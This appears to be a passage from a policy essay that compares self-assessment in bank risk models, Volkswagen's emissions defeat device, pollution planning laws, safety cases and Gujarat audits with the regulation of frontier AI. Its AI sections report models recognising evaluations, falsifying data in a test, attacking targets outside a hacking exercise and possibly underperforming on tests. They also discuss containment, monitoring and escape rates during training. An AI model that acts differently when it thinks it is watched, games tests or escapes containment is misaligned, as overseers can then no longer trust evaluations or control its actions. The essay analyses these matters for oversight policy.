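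The largest errors were among the loans that looked safest, where a small reduction in the estimated default rate lowers the capital requirement most. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks predicted that 0.06 per cent would default and 0.53 per cent did. They held €1.90 of capital for every €100 of unsecured lending in this group, when the actual default rate would have required €6.10. Across all the loans under the banks' own models, actual default rates would have required €34.7 billion more capital, 76 per cent above what the banks had to hold.

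### Did the banks know?

The interest rates suggest that they did. A bank that really thought these loans were safer should have charged less for them, but the banks charged more, even to the same company in the same year. A bank sets interest rates to make money, so the rate is likely to reflect what the bank believes about the borrower.

This evidence has weaknesses. The register does not record interest rates, so Behn and colleagues inferred them from repayments and company accounts, which was possible for only a small share of the loans. A bank may also charge more for reasons other than the risk of default. However, the pattern of errors fits the banks' incentives. Banks with little capital to spare reported lower probabilities of default for the same company than banks with plenty, and so did banks that depended more on lending for their income. The larger banks among the 45 understated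 risk less, which fits less well.

The banks could have known about the bias even if no one falsified a figure. Estimates for existing loans did not change significantly when the loans moved from the standard approach to the bank's own model. The bias appeared in new loans. The actual default rate minus the predicted rate was 0.8 percentage points higher in 2009, and 1 percentage point higher in 2010, for loans made in the year after the reform than for those made in the year before it. One plausible reason is that some of the models' inputs, such as the quality of a company's management, are matters of judgement. A loan officer with doubts had less reason to record them once doing so would raise the bank's capital requirement. Behn and colleagues stress that their study is not about outright fraud and compare the effect to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable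 once people have a reason to influence it.

The models that banks used to set capital still ranked borrowers well by their likelihood of default, and did so better than models awaiting approval. But the models in use set the overall level of risk too low.

### The regulators' reply

Annual checks evidently did not remove the bias, which lasted at least until the study's final year. Closer outside inspection did more to correct it. In 2013 the European Central Bank reviewed the loans of 25 German banks, which then had to set aside about €3 billion more for losses on lending to companies. Banks that relied more on their own models tended to need larger corrections, though the correlation was only 0.33.

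In 2017 the Basel Committee also agreed to limit how much a bank could gain from a low estimate. A bank may still use its own models, but under this limit, called an output floor, its total risk-weighted assets, on which its capital requirement depends, may not fall below 72.5 per cent of what the standard approach would give. A bank that made only loans like the €10 million one above would need at least €580,000 of capital for each, however low its estimates, almost the same amount as an estimate of 0.49 per cent would have required.

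The floor's great advantage is that a supervisor can enforce it without proving that any estimate was false. But a bank whose requirement has reached the floor no longer saves capital by choosing a safer borrower, so the floor partly restores the problem that Basel II was meant to solve. The committee also set a minimum of 0.05 per cent for the default estimate on a company loan. That would have changed little in Germany, where the average estimate in the safest-looking quarter was already 0.06 per cent.

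### A test that a car could recognise

Volkswagen could not choose its own emissions figures. American regulators set both the limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs and help form smog, and the procedure for measuring them. In the laboratory, a driver runs the car on rollers through a prescribed sequence of speeds. Two competent laboratories should get nearly the same reading from the same car, so the test would have high inter-rater agreement.

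The procedure was also easy for software to recognise because it never changed. According to the official notice of violation, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software recognised the test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. On rollers, for example, the wheels turn but nobody needs to steer. When the signals matched the test, the software switched the emissions controls fully on. In normal driving it reduced them, which saved the extra fuel or cleaning fluid that full control requires. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

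The research that exposed this was meant to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could be clean. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, expected the versions sold in America to prove the point, and commissioned West Virginia University to test a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. Engineers tested the cars in the laboratory and on the road from March to May 2013, according to a timeline by Thiruvengadam (2019).

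*WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (WVU Today, 2015) reports that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount on the road and the other 5 to 20 times. The BMW stayed within the limit in most conditions, which made it hard to blame the roads or the measuring equipment. Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall in December 2014, but its engineers did not admit to California's regulator that they had used a "defeat device" until September 2015. Cars with the software had been on sale since the 2009 model year. The EPA tested only a few dozen vehicles a year, and neither its own checks nor those of the manufacturers had revealed the excess emissions.

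The Clean Air Act already prohibited defeat devices, so Volkswagen had not found a gap in the law. The prohibition did some of what Braithwaite wants from an overriding principle, since Volkswagen could not defend itself by saying that its cars had passed the test. But it did little to deter the company while regulators measured emissions almost entirely in the laboratory.

The bias in banks' risk models was also harder to expose than Volkswagen's cheating. It was spread over thousands of judgements, and Behn and colleagues needed a confidential register and several years of default data to detect it. Volkswagen's cheating was deliberate and far larger relative to the limit, and testing two cars was enough to show that something was wrong.

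### Testing on real roads

A week after sending Volkswagen a notice of violation, the EPA told manufacturers that it would add tests designed to find defeat devices, according to Vehicle Service Pros' *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* (2015). The European Union went further and, since September 2017, has required new types of car to pass both the laboratory test and a test on public roads with portable measuring equipment on board. Traffic, hills, weather and the driver's habits vary between trips, so software cannot recognise the road test simply by matching a known sequence.

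The road test is less precise. Because results vary with conditions, the European Union at first let cars emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road. A car that emitted fifteen times the limit would still fail. The rules also restrict the test to certain temperatures and mixes of roads, so a manufacturer could in principle design a car to meet the limit only under those conditions, though it would gain much less by doing so.

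In both tests the regulator sets the limit as an exact number, but the conditions of the road test are harder to predict. A regulator could make a test of an AI model's hacking ability harder to predict in a similar way, by keeping the exercises secret.

### When developers set and apply their own thresholds

A frontier developer that sets its own capability thresholds and runs its own tests has the same kind of incentive as the banks, because a higher rating means more safeguards, more monitoring and sometimes a later release. In one respect the developer has more freedom than a bank, which could not change an approved model without permission and did not write the formula that turned its estimate into a capital requirement. OpenAI chooses its tests, its thresholds and most of the consequences. *GPT 6 Astra the System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra,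 notes that the company was replacing two of its older tests for the Critical level. The change may have been an improvement, since tests do go out of date, but a bank would have needed permission to make a similar one.

The same commentary reports that in some of these tests OpenAI counted Astra's refusals to answer as successes, which gives a deliberately high estimate of what the model can do. A company seeking the lowest possible rating would be very unlikely to choose this method.

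Documented disputes over whether a model has crossed a threshold are rare. The argument about GPT-5.3-Codex was over the safeguards that followed from the High rating OpenAI had already given it. The closest case to a dispute over a rating itself concerned the biological abilities of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026 and rated High but not Critical. According to thezvi, OpenAI's own tests showed little progress since GPT-6 Astra, but an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Another outside evaluator, SecureBio, found gains in some areas and losses in others, and two experts thought the model's ideas about possible threats were weak overall.

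These results show that a rating can depend on who runs the tests and which ones they choose. They do not show that OpenAI picked a convenient answer, because the outside evaluators also disagreed with one another, and Sequitur could have found a large improvement in a model that was still below Critical. Thezvi doubted that the model belonged at that level but was not confident.

OpenAI has also reached conclusions that went against its own interests. It rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for its ability to speed up AI research. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model it released with that rating. Self-assessment is therefore not always lenient, but it can still be biased on average. The German banks did not understate every risk either, and Behn and colleagues could measure their average bias only because they had hundreds of thousands of observations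 and a count of actual defaults. A developer rates a few models a year, and usually no later event shows whether a rating was right, so a bias as large as the banks' could persist for years without anyone being able to demonstrate it.

The bank study does suggest that a regulator could look at a developer's sales material and internal security rules. These can indicate what the company believes about its model, as an interest rate can indicate what a bank believes about a loan. If a developer rated a model below its cyber threshold while telling customers that it could replace their best security testers, officials would have good reason to ask for the test results.

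A legislature could also borrow the idea of the output floor by requiring every model above a certain size to have basic monitoring and protection against theft, whatever the developer's tests show. The drawback, as in banking, is that a developer with a harmless model would pay for safeguards it did not need.

### When a model recognises a test

Fixed tests in AI can also mislead when the developer is honest. Volkswagen's engineers had to write code that recognised the laboratory, but an AI model can infer from the details of a task that it is probably being tested, even though nobody designed it to do so. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. They usually measure it by counting how often a model mentions a test in the reasoning it writes before acting, so they miss cases where the model makes this inference without writing it down.

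OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the most detailed figures. OpenAI simulated how Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, would have continued 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff. A monitoring system flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6 per cent of the tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol. Astra might have behaved better partly because it more often suspected it was being tested.

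OpenAI checked this by leaving out the tasks in which either model showed such awareness. Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags, so the suspicions it wrote down do not explain the improvement, though any it did not write down still could.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found higher rates of test awareness when it examined a near-final version of Astra. The model showed awareness of being tested in 41.1 per cent of samples at a high setting for reasoning effort and 50.6 per cent at the maximum. An older model, GPT-5.5, showed it in 27.7 per cent at the high setting. In one of Apollo's exercises, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, a rate about two hundred times lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction, because Astra so often recognised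 the test and because Apollo had only three days.

A defeat device always makes a car look cleaner in the laboratory than it is, but evaluation awareness can make a model look either better or worse. A model can look worse if it takes risks because it takes its environment to be simulated. Britain's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment. When the instructions did not mention whether internet access was allowed, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, but the institute could not tell how much this influenced its behaviour.

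If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly identifies as fake, these runs are much weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world. But it could also attack a real target that it mistakes for a fake one. The institute notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before going beyond their instructions.

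The problem appears to be growing. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by thezvi, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Thezvi suspects that this also explains the flat biology scores, because a model that detects a test may not do its best. But a model that had made little progress would produce the same scores. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that as models improve, "understanding exactly what they can do gets harder", according to CNA's *OpenAI launches new Astra model amid growing scrutiny over agents' safety*.

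How a model's awareness of being tested affects a prescribed test depends on what the test measures. If a law required 200 named hacking exercises, a model that solved them would have proved that it had the skill, whether or not it believed it was being tested. A model that failed them might lack the skill or might not have tried. A high score could therefore justify extra safeguards, but a low score should not excuse a developer from them. Tests of how a model chooses to behave are harder to use, since awareness can distort the result in either direction. OpenAI suggests treating evaluations in which a model reasons about how it will be graded much like those whose questions it saw in training.

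### The nearest thing to a road test

OpenAI's simulation of past coding tasks resembles the road test for cars, because the tasks came from real work. The simulation was fairly realistic. When another model had to pick the genuine record from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean that it could not tell them apart. But coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff are weak evidence of how a model would respond to a user who wants to attack a power grid, and OpenAI cautions that the results do not directly measure safety outside the company.

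Monitoring a model after release comes even closer to testing a car on the road. OpenAI now monitors Astra for misbehaviour whenever a customer's task involves tools. This can reveal how often a model exceeds its instructions in ordinary use, where there are fewer signs that it is being tested. For the gravest dangers, however, a regulator cannot copy the road tests used for diesel cars. Test-driving a dirty car adds a little pollution, but giving a dangerous model real targets to see whether it would attack them could cause the harm that the test was meant to prevent.

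## Pollution plans and safety cases: when a duty to assess oneself changes practice

The best evidence that a procedural duty can reduce harm comes from American state laws that made factories study their own use of toxic chemicals. A factory may save money by discovering how much it wastes, whereas German banks saved money by underestimating the risk of their own loans.

### A plan that nobody has to carry out

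The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act of 1989 covers plants with at least ten full-time employees that use large amounts of a listed chemical, typically at least 10,000 pounds a year, or 25,000 pounds if the plant makes or processes the chemical. Every year the plant must report how much it used and how much became waste, and pay a fee. Every two years it must write or update a plan for using less.

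The plan has to account for the chemical from purchase to disposal. Suppose a metalworking plant buys 40,000 pounds of solvent a year to clean parts and sends 22,000 pounds away as waste. The other 18,000 pounds probably escaped into the air. The plant then works out the solvent's full cost, including disposal and protective equipment, and considers alternatives such as a water-based cleaner. A state-certified planner must confirm that the plan meets the legal requirements. The plant keeps the plan and sends the state a summary.

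The plant does not have to adopt any of the alternatives. Coglianese and Lazer's reasoning suggests that it will adopt only the ones that pay for themselves.

According to the state's own figures, adjusted for production, plants that had reported since 1990 cut their use of toxic chemicals by about 40 per cent by 2005 and their on-site releases by about 90 per cent. But reported releases fell across the whole country in those years, so these cuts cannot all be attributed to the law.

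### What fourteen planning laws achieved

Lori Bennear, an environmental economist, separated the effect of planning laws from the national trend by comparing plants in the fourteen states that had such laws with plants elsewhere (Bennear 2007, *Are management-based regulations effective?*). She used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register to which plants report their releases of listed chemicals each year.

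Bennear estimated that planning laws cut plants' releases by about 30 per cent compared with what they would otherwise have been. Suppose, for example, that a plant in a planning state cut its releases from 100,000 pounds to 49,000, while similar plants elsewhere went from 100,000 to 70,000. Only the extra 21,000 pounds, or 30 per cent of the 70,000 that the plant would presumably have released without the law, would count as the law's effect. Plants under planning laws were also more likely to report changing their processes to produce less waste.

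Bennear could detect the effect for only about six years after a state adopted its law. Plants may have used up the cheap improvements while plants in other states caught up, in which case the law still brought cleaner air several years sooner. Or planning may have become a routine that consultants completed every two years. Massachusetts changed its law in 2006 to let experienced plants substitute other kinds of environmental planning, which suggests the state also saw diminishing returns from repeating the exercise.

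The main weakness of the study is that the plants supplied the data. A plant only has to report a chemical if it uses more than a certain amount. If a plant cuts its use from 10,500 pounds to 9,900, its reported releases can drop to zero even though its actual releases have hardly changed. In a later study, Bennear estimated that this could explain up to 40 per cent of the decline in reported releases in Massachusetts. Comparing states does not fully remove the problem, because plants in planning states had the extra incentive of no longer having to write a plan if they got below the threshold.

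Errors could also make Bennear's estimate too low. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a working paper on pollution planning, notes that closer monitoring by regulators can raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether they can verify the reports. Similarly, a plant that measures its solvent properly for the first time may find that it had been releasing more than it thought. Its reported releases would then rise even as its practice improved.

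The states also chose whether to pass these laws. If public pressure on polluters was already growing in the states that did, some of the 30 per cent is due to that pressure. The study also measured chemicals in pounds, so a plant could improve its figures by replacing a large amount of a mild chemical with a small amount of a more poisonous one.

Even with these doubts, this is better evidence than exists for any AI law, and it suggests that compulsory planning changed what factories did for some years. Planning without legal force did worse. Under a programme called Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's trade association required its members to assess accident risks, plan for emergencies and train staff (Coglianese and Nash, *Management-Based Strategies*, 2006). King and Lenox found in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that members reduced their pollution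 more slowly than other chemical companies. At the time, no outsider checked whether members complied, and the association did not punish those that didn't. Companies with a poor record may have had more reason to join, but King and Lenox found no sign that joining helped.

### From equipment lists to safety cases

A company can fail to cut its solvent use without killing anyone, but a failure on an oil platform or an aircraft can be fatal. For these, regulators often demand a safety case, in which the operator has to argue that the whole system is safe enough.

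On 6 July 1988 an explosion on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the British North Sea, started a fire that killed 167 people. Maintenance workers had removed a safety valve from a pump, and the night shift started the pump without knowing the valve was missing. The platform had a system of paper permits that should have warned them. Neighbouring platforms kept sending oil and gas through pipelines connected to Piper Alpha after the fire started.

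Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, reported in 1990. At the time, British rules specified much of the safety equipment platforms had to carry. Government inspectors had visited Piper Alpha the month before the disaster without spotting the failings in the permit system, and Cullen considered their visit superficial. He recommended that operators instead have to show that they had found and controlled the major hazards on each platform. The government accepted all 106 of his recommendations and moved offshore safety to a different regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE).

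Regulations passed in 1992 required operators to submit a safety case for each platform, and from late 1995 no platform could operate until the HSE had accepted its case. The operator had to show that it had reduced the risk as far as "reasonably practicable", which in British law means taking every precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Each platform also needed a refuge where the crew could survive a fire until they escaped, and the chance of losing that refuge in an accident had to be below one in 1,000 a year. If two hundred platforms had each been at that limit, the industry would have expected to lose one refuge every five years on average.

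No fire or explosion on a British platform since Piper Alpha has killed nearly as many people, but such disasters are rare, so their absence proves little. Oil and gas leaks happen often enough to track. Major and significant leaks roughly halved between the late 1990s and 2008–09, when the HSE recorded 61, but rose to 85 the following year. The industry then ran a campaign to halve all leaks in three years and nearly succeeded.

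It is hard to say how much of this came from safety cases. The HSE began collecting leak figures systematically only in 1992, so there is no good record of earlier years. Much of the fall came during a campaign against leaks that the HSE launched in 2000, well after every platform had an accepted case. The government had also introduced a prescriptive rule in 1989, before Cullen reported, requiring operators to fit emergency valves that could cut a platform off from its pipelines. This addressed one of the reasons the Piper Alpha fire had been so deadly.

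An accepted safety case did not guarantee good upkeep either. Between 2004 and 2007 the HSE inspected about a hundred installations and found many in poor physical condition. Maintenance was overdue on equipment that the crew's safety depended on, even though operators had relied on that equipment working when they argued that their platforms were safe.

### The aircraft that everyone knew was safe

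On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod patrol aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All fourteen people on board died. Fuel had most probably escaped and touched a very hot air pipe in a compartment where the crew could not fight a fire.

BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had prepared the Nimrod's safety case for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, concluded that competent work on the safety case would have exposed the danger and prevented the loss.

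He traced the failure to the assumption, among the people who wrote and reviewed the case, that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than thirty years. They therefore treated the work as documenting its safety. When BAE Systems presented the case as finished, about 40 per cent of the hazards in it were still "open" and another 30 per cent "unclassified". The case included the possibility of fire in the compartment concerned but rated it improbable. A hot-air duct had burst on another Nimrod in 2004, but this did not lead to a proper reassessment of the fire risk. QinetiQ supported the sign-off without having read the reports.

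This is paper compliance, but it differs from the employers' equal-opportunity offices that Edelman studied. The Nimrod safety case contained real analysis, including a list of unresolved hazards that should have worried any reader. Haddon-Cave proposed retaining safety cases but calling them "risk cases", keeping them short and having the people who run the equipment write them.

### Arguing for safety or looking for danger

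Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks safety cases have a more basic problem than poor workmanship. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argued that people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is safe and undervalue evidence that it isn't. She thinks safety engineers should instead look for ways the system could cause an accident. She also objected that safety cases had spread without much evidence that they work, whereas commercial aviation had achieved an excellent safety record with detailed rules.

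Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two computer scientists who work on safety cases, accept that confirmation bias is a danger but think a better method can limit it. Their *Assurance 2.0* (2020) requires the writers of a case to search for "defeaters", reasons why a step in the argument might be wrong, and to record how they resolved each one. Other people can more easily challenge an engineer's assumption, such as that a pipe can't ignite fuel, if it appears in a published argument.

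That reply is convincing when somebody reads the arguments. In the Nimrod case, doubts were recorded as open hazards, but no one with the power to stop the work acted on them. Leveson's comparison with aviation also applies poorly to frontier AI. Airliners resemble one another and make millions of flights, so regulators can learn which detailed rules work. Large training runs are too few and too varied for regulators to learn this way.

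### A safety case for a training run

Safety cases usually concern deployment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), for example, refers to systems that are "acceptably safe to deploy". For a frontier model, a safety case made at deployment may come too late, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI's own tests. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already argued that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

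On 28 September 2026 OpenAI took up this idea and proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that those for AI could yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the proposed guidelines cover only this stage of training, not the use of models inside the company or by customers.

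The argument has to cover three layers of protection.

| Layer | What the developer has to show | Evidence OpenAI suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | Training does not reward the model for misbehaving | Automated and human review of the training tasks; tracking whether the model recognises tests |
| Containment | A model that misbehaves cannot get out | Attacks on the isolation system by versions of the model from the current run; records of the agents' activity that nobody can alter |
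| Monitoring | Staff will notice misbehaviour and stop it in time | Monitors tuned to miss very little; alerts that pause the run if nobody responds |

Some of this work also benefits the developer, just as finding wasted solvent saves a factory money. For example, repairing a training task that rewards cheating makes the model both more useful and safer. Isolating thousands of machines from the internet mostly adds cost, and Bennear's evidence and Coglianese and Lazer's reasoning suggest that a developer's commitment is most likely to fade on measures like this.

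The developer also has to explain in the safety case how the layers combine. Suppose a model escapes containment in one of every 1,000 training episodes and the monitor misses one escape in 100. A run of a million episodes would then have 1,000 escapes, ten of them unnoticed. The figure of ten assumes that the layers fail independently. If a model clever enough to escape is also good at hiding what it did, the monitor might miss half the escapes, or 500. Multiplying the two failure rates without checking for independence would repeat the Nimrod mistake of assuming what should have been tested.

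#### Who reviews the argument

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese financial news report by 卜, gives the fullest account of the review process. Another team member writes a dissent that looks for weaknesses in the safety case and estimates the risk separately, and the team running the training must reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the case, the company must be ready to pause every run that depends on it.

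An individual veto is a stronger check than the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, which OpenAI's leaders may reject. The required dissent also answers part of Leveson's criticism. But everyone in the process works for OpenAI. The research leader who can veto a run is also responsible for it, although the guidelines would count the safety case and incident response in that leader's performance review.

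Thezvi would add vetoes for the board and for ordinary technical staff, so that one level of management doesn't hold all the veto power. He also thinks a model's attempt to break its limits should count as an incident even if something stopped it. OpenAI would then count the near misses that California's reporting law leaves out. More broadly, he worries that checking off a list of known problems, however long, would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

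#### What happened in November

The guidelines were recommendations that OpenAI was still putting into practice. By November it had built part of the process into its computers. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes a system called Control Room, which gives each research job an identity number. Whenever a job requests output from a model, the system checks whether the job still has permission to run. Within 35 seconds of an order to stop, the model stops producing output for that job. If Control Room breaks down, every request is refused. Any research job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case.

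This link gives the safety case a practical force that a Massachusetts pollution plan never had, because a researcher without an approved case should not be able to run the job. But software can only confirm that somebody approved the case, not whether it is sound, so the same check would have cleared the Nimrod, whose safety case had been approved.

The 35 seconds also start only after a person or monitoring system has decided to stop the job. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI aimed in August to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. Staff then had 30 minutes to show that it was a false alarm, or they were expected to pause the work. If those limits still apply, a model could carry on for about an hour, which is still far less than the two and a half days that the attack on Hugging Face lasted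 in July.

On 18 November OpenAI extended the approach beyond training by requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before release to customers. During training, the model has no live internet access, and teams of OpenAI's strongest models repeatedly try to break out of the isolation system or contact agents they should not be able to reach. OpenAI acknowledged that these requirements slow its releases.

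#### What an outsider can check

So far, outsiders can verify very little of this. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has released no independent tests of Control Room and no figures on how often it has stopped a job or how many alarms were false. The September guidelines call for auditors to have enough access to check a safety case and for OpenAI to publish its findings after it investigates a serious incident, so the public would learn most about a safety case after it had failed.

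Transluce, an outside research lab that OpenAI chose to examine its alignment tests, will receive some safety case documentation during a six-week assessment. But thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and that neither it nor the three other assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

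OpenAI has since suggested making the idea an industry standard. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports a proposal by OpenAI's chief executive and president that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass an agreed limit on capability. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare across laboratories and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's own figures, and the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

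### Drafting a duty for a training run

OpenAI now wants some of these duties to become law. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, wrote in September that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*) and called for mandatory national requirements. A legislature that took up the offer might begin with one sentence:

> Before starting or continuing a frontier training run, the developer must assess and mitigate serious risks.

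A developer could satisfy this duty with a short memo concluding that the risks are low. Five additions to the duty would make that harder, but each has a drawback.

**A fixed question.**

> The assessment must explain how the model could gain access to an outside computer system without permission, or prevent staff from noticing or stopping it, and any other way in which the run could cause serious harm.

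The Nimrod safety case was written to document that a familiar aircraft was safe. By contrast, a developer asked how its model could escape has to support the answer that it couldn't. Massachusetts plants similarly had to account for every pound of a named chemical, which left less room for general assurances about good practice. When the legislature names a danger, however, it risks Diver's misspecification, because every developer will concentrate on that danger. The closing words about "any other way" only partly prevent this because they are as vague as the original duty.

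**Thresholds set before testing.**

> Before testing begins, the developer must file with the regulator the results that would forbid the run.

BAE Systems could present the Nimrod safety case as finished with most of its hazards still open or unclassified because no one had set a limit on how many could remain so. OpenAI's guidelines call for thresholds that block a run if the model recognises tests too often, but a company that sets a threshold privately can also change it without telling anyone.

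Good thresholds require a lot of testing. To be 95 per cent confident that a model escapes in fewer than one attempt in 1,000, a developer needs about 3,000 attempts without an escape, since a model with exactly that escape rate would get through 3,000 attempts without escaping only 5 per cent of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰). At that rate, a run of a million episodes could still have about 1,000 escapes. Showing with the same confidence that the expected number is below one would take about three million attempts without an escape, which is more than the run. The developer therefore needs to combine a threshold for containment with one for monitoring, and to test whether containment and monitoring fail together.

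**A duty to record contrary evidence.**

> The developer must record every test result, incident and staff objection that counts against its assessment, and explain why the conclusion still stands.

This addresses Leveson's complaint about one-sided arguments. It would have required somebody to explain why the burst duct of 2004 did not change the Nimrod's fire rating. It also increases a company's legal risk, because a plaintiff's lawyer would look for exactly this kind of record of doubts after an accident. A cautious company might respond by running fewer tests or discouraging written objections. The legislature could keep the record out of private lawsuits, but that would deprive people harmed by the model of useful evidence.

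**An independent challenger.**

Someone the developer does not employ and cannot dismiss must try to prove the assessment wrong, using tests they choose themselves, and send the findings directly to the regulator.

QinetiQ was formally independent and still approved a case it hadn't read, so the challenger's duty has to be to attack the case, not just approve it. The challenger also addresses a weakness in OpenAI's guidelines, under which the dissenter is a colleague of the people whose work is under attack. Adding a challenger takes time and weakens security, since an outsider needs access to some of the most valuable secrets in the industry. There is also a lot to review. After the Hugging Face attack, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material that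 they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a human researcher's.

**A stated consequence.**

> If a result crosses a filed threshold, or the developer cannot answer the challenger's objection, the run may not start. A run already under way must stop within an hour and may resume only when the regulator has accepted a revised assessment.

Massachusetts plants could ignore even an excellent pollution plan, and the measurable benefit of planning laws faded after about six years. North Sea operators faced a more serious consequence, because a platform could not produce oil without an accepted safety case. *Control Room* suggests that a developer could stop a run within an hour if its monitors catch the problem.

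This is the most expensive addition. Suppose a training run costs $3 million a day and the monitors raise two false alarms a month, each stopping the run for two days. The developer would lose $12 million a month. That would give it a strong motive to file looser thresholds at the start, and also a legitimate reason to build better monitors. The length of each stoppage would depend on the regulator. If officials took three weeks to read a revised assessment, one false alarm would cost $63 million.

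## Who audits, who pays and against what standard

In most industries, companies choose and pay the outside auditors who check their work. Four economists tested how much this matters in the Indian state of Gujarat by changing the arrangement for about half of a group of factories and keeping it for the rest.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the plant's air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the state regulator.

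The court had foreseen the conflict of interest. Audit teams needed scientific degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certification for filing false reports.

Audit prices suggested that these safeguards were failing. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but properly sampling and analysing the pollution from a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) infer that auditors often skipped some measurements. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it hardly reviewed them.

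With the regulator's help, the economists took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly placed 233 of them under a new system for two years. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
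3. Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, whose auditors did not expect it. The legal limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The auditors had reported 73 per cent of plants at between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, and only 7 per cent above it. When the colleges repeated the readings, they found 19 per cent of plants in that range and 59 per cent above the limit.

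The auditors had evidently invented many of their figures. A number slightly below the limit would pass a plant without looking suspiciously clean. If plants had instead been aiming for that level to save money on filters, the repeat readings would also have clustered there, but they did not.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at plants they had been assigned than at plants that had hired them. The improvement therefore did not come from more honest firms joining the new system.

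About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, which fits the regulator's practice of keeping its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, about a tenth of the plants had lost their water or electricity at least once as a penalty.

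The 150-milligram limit was equally precise under both systems, so its wording explains none of the improvement. The systems differed in the reasons they gave auditors to report the truth. Random assignment also makes this stronger evidence of causation than the comparisons of German loans or American planning laws.

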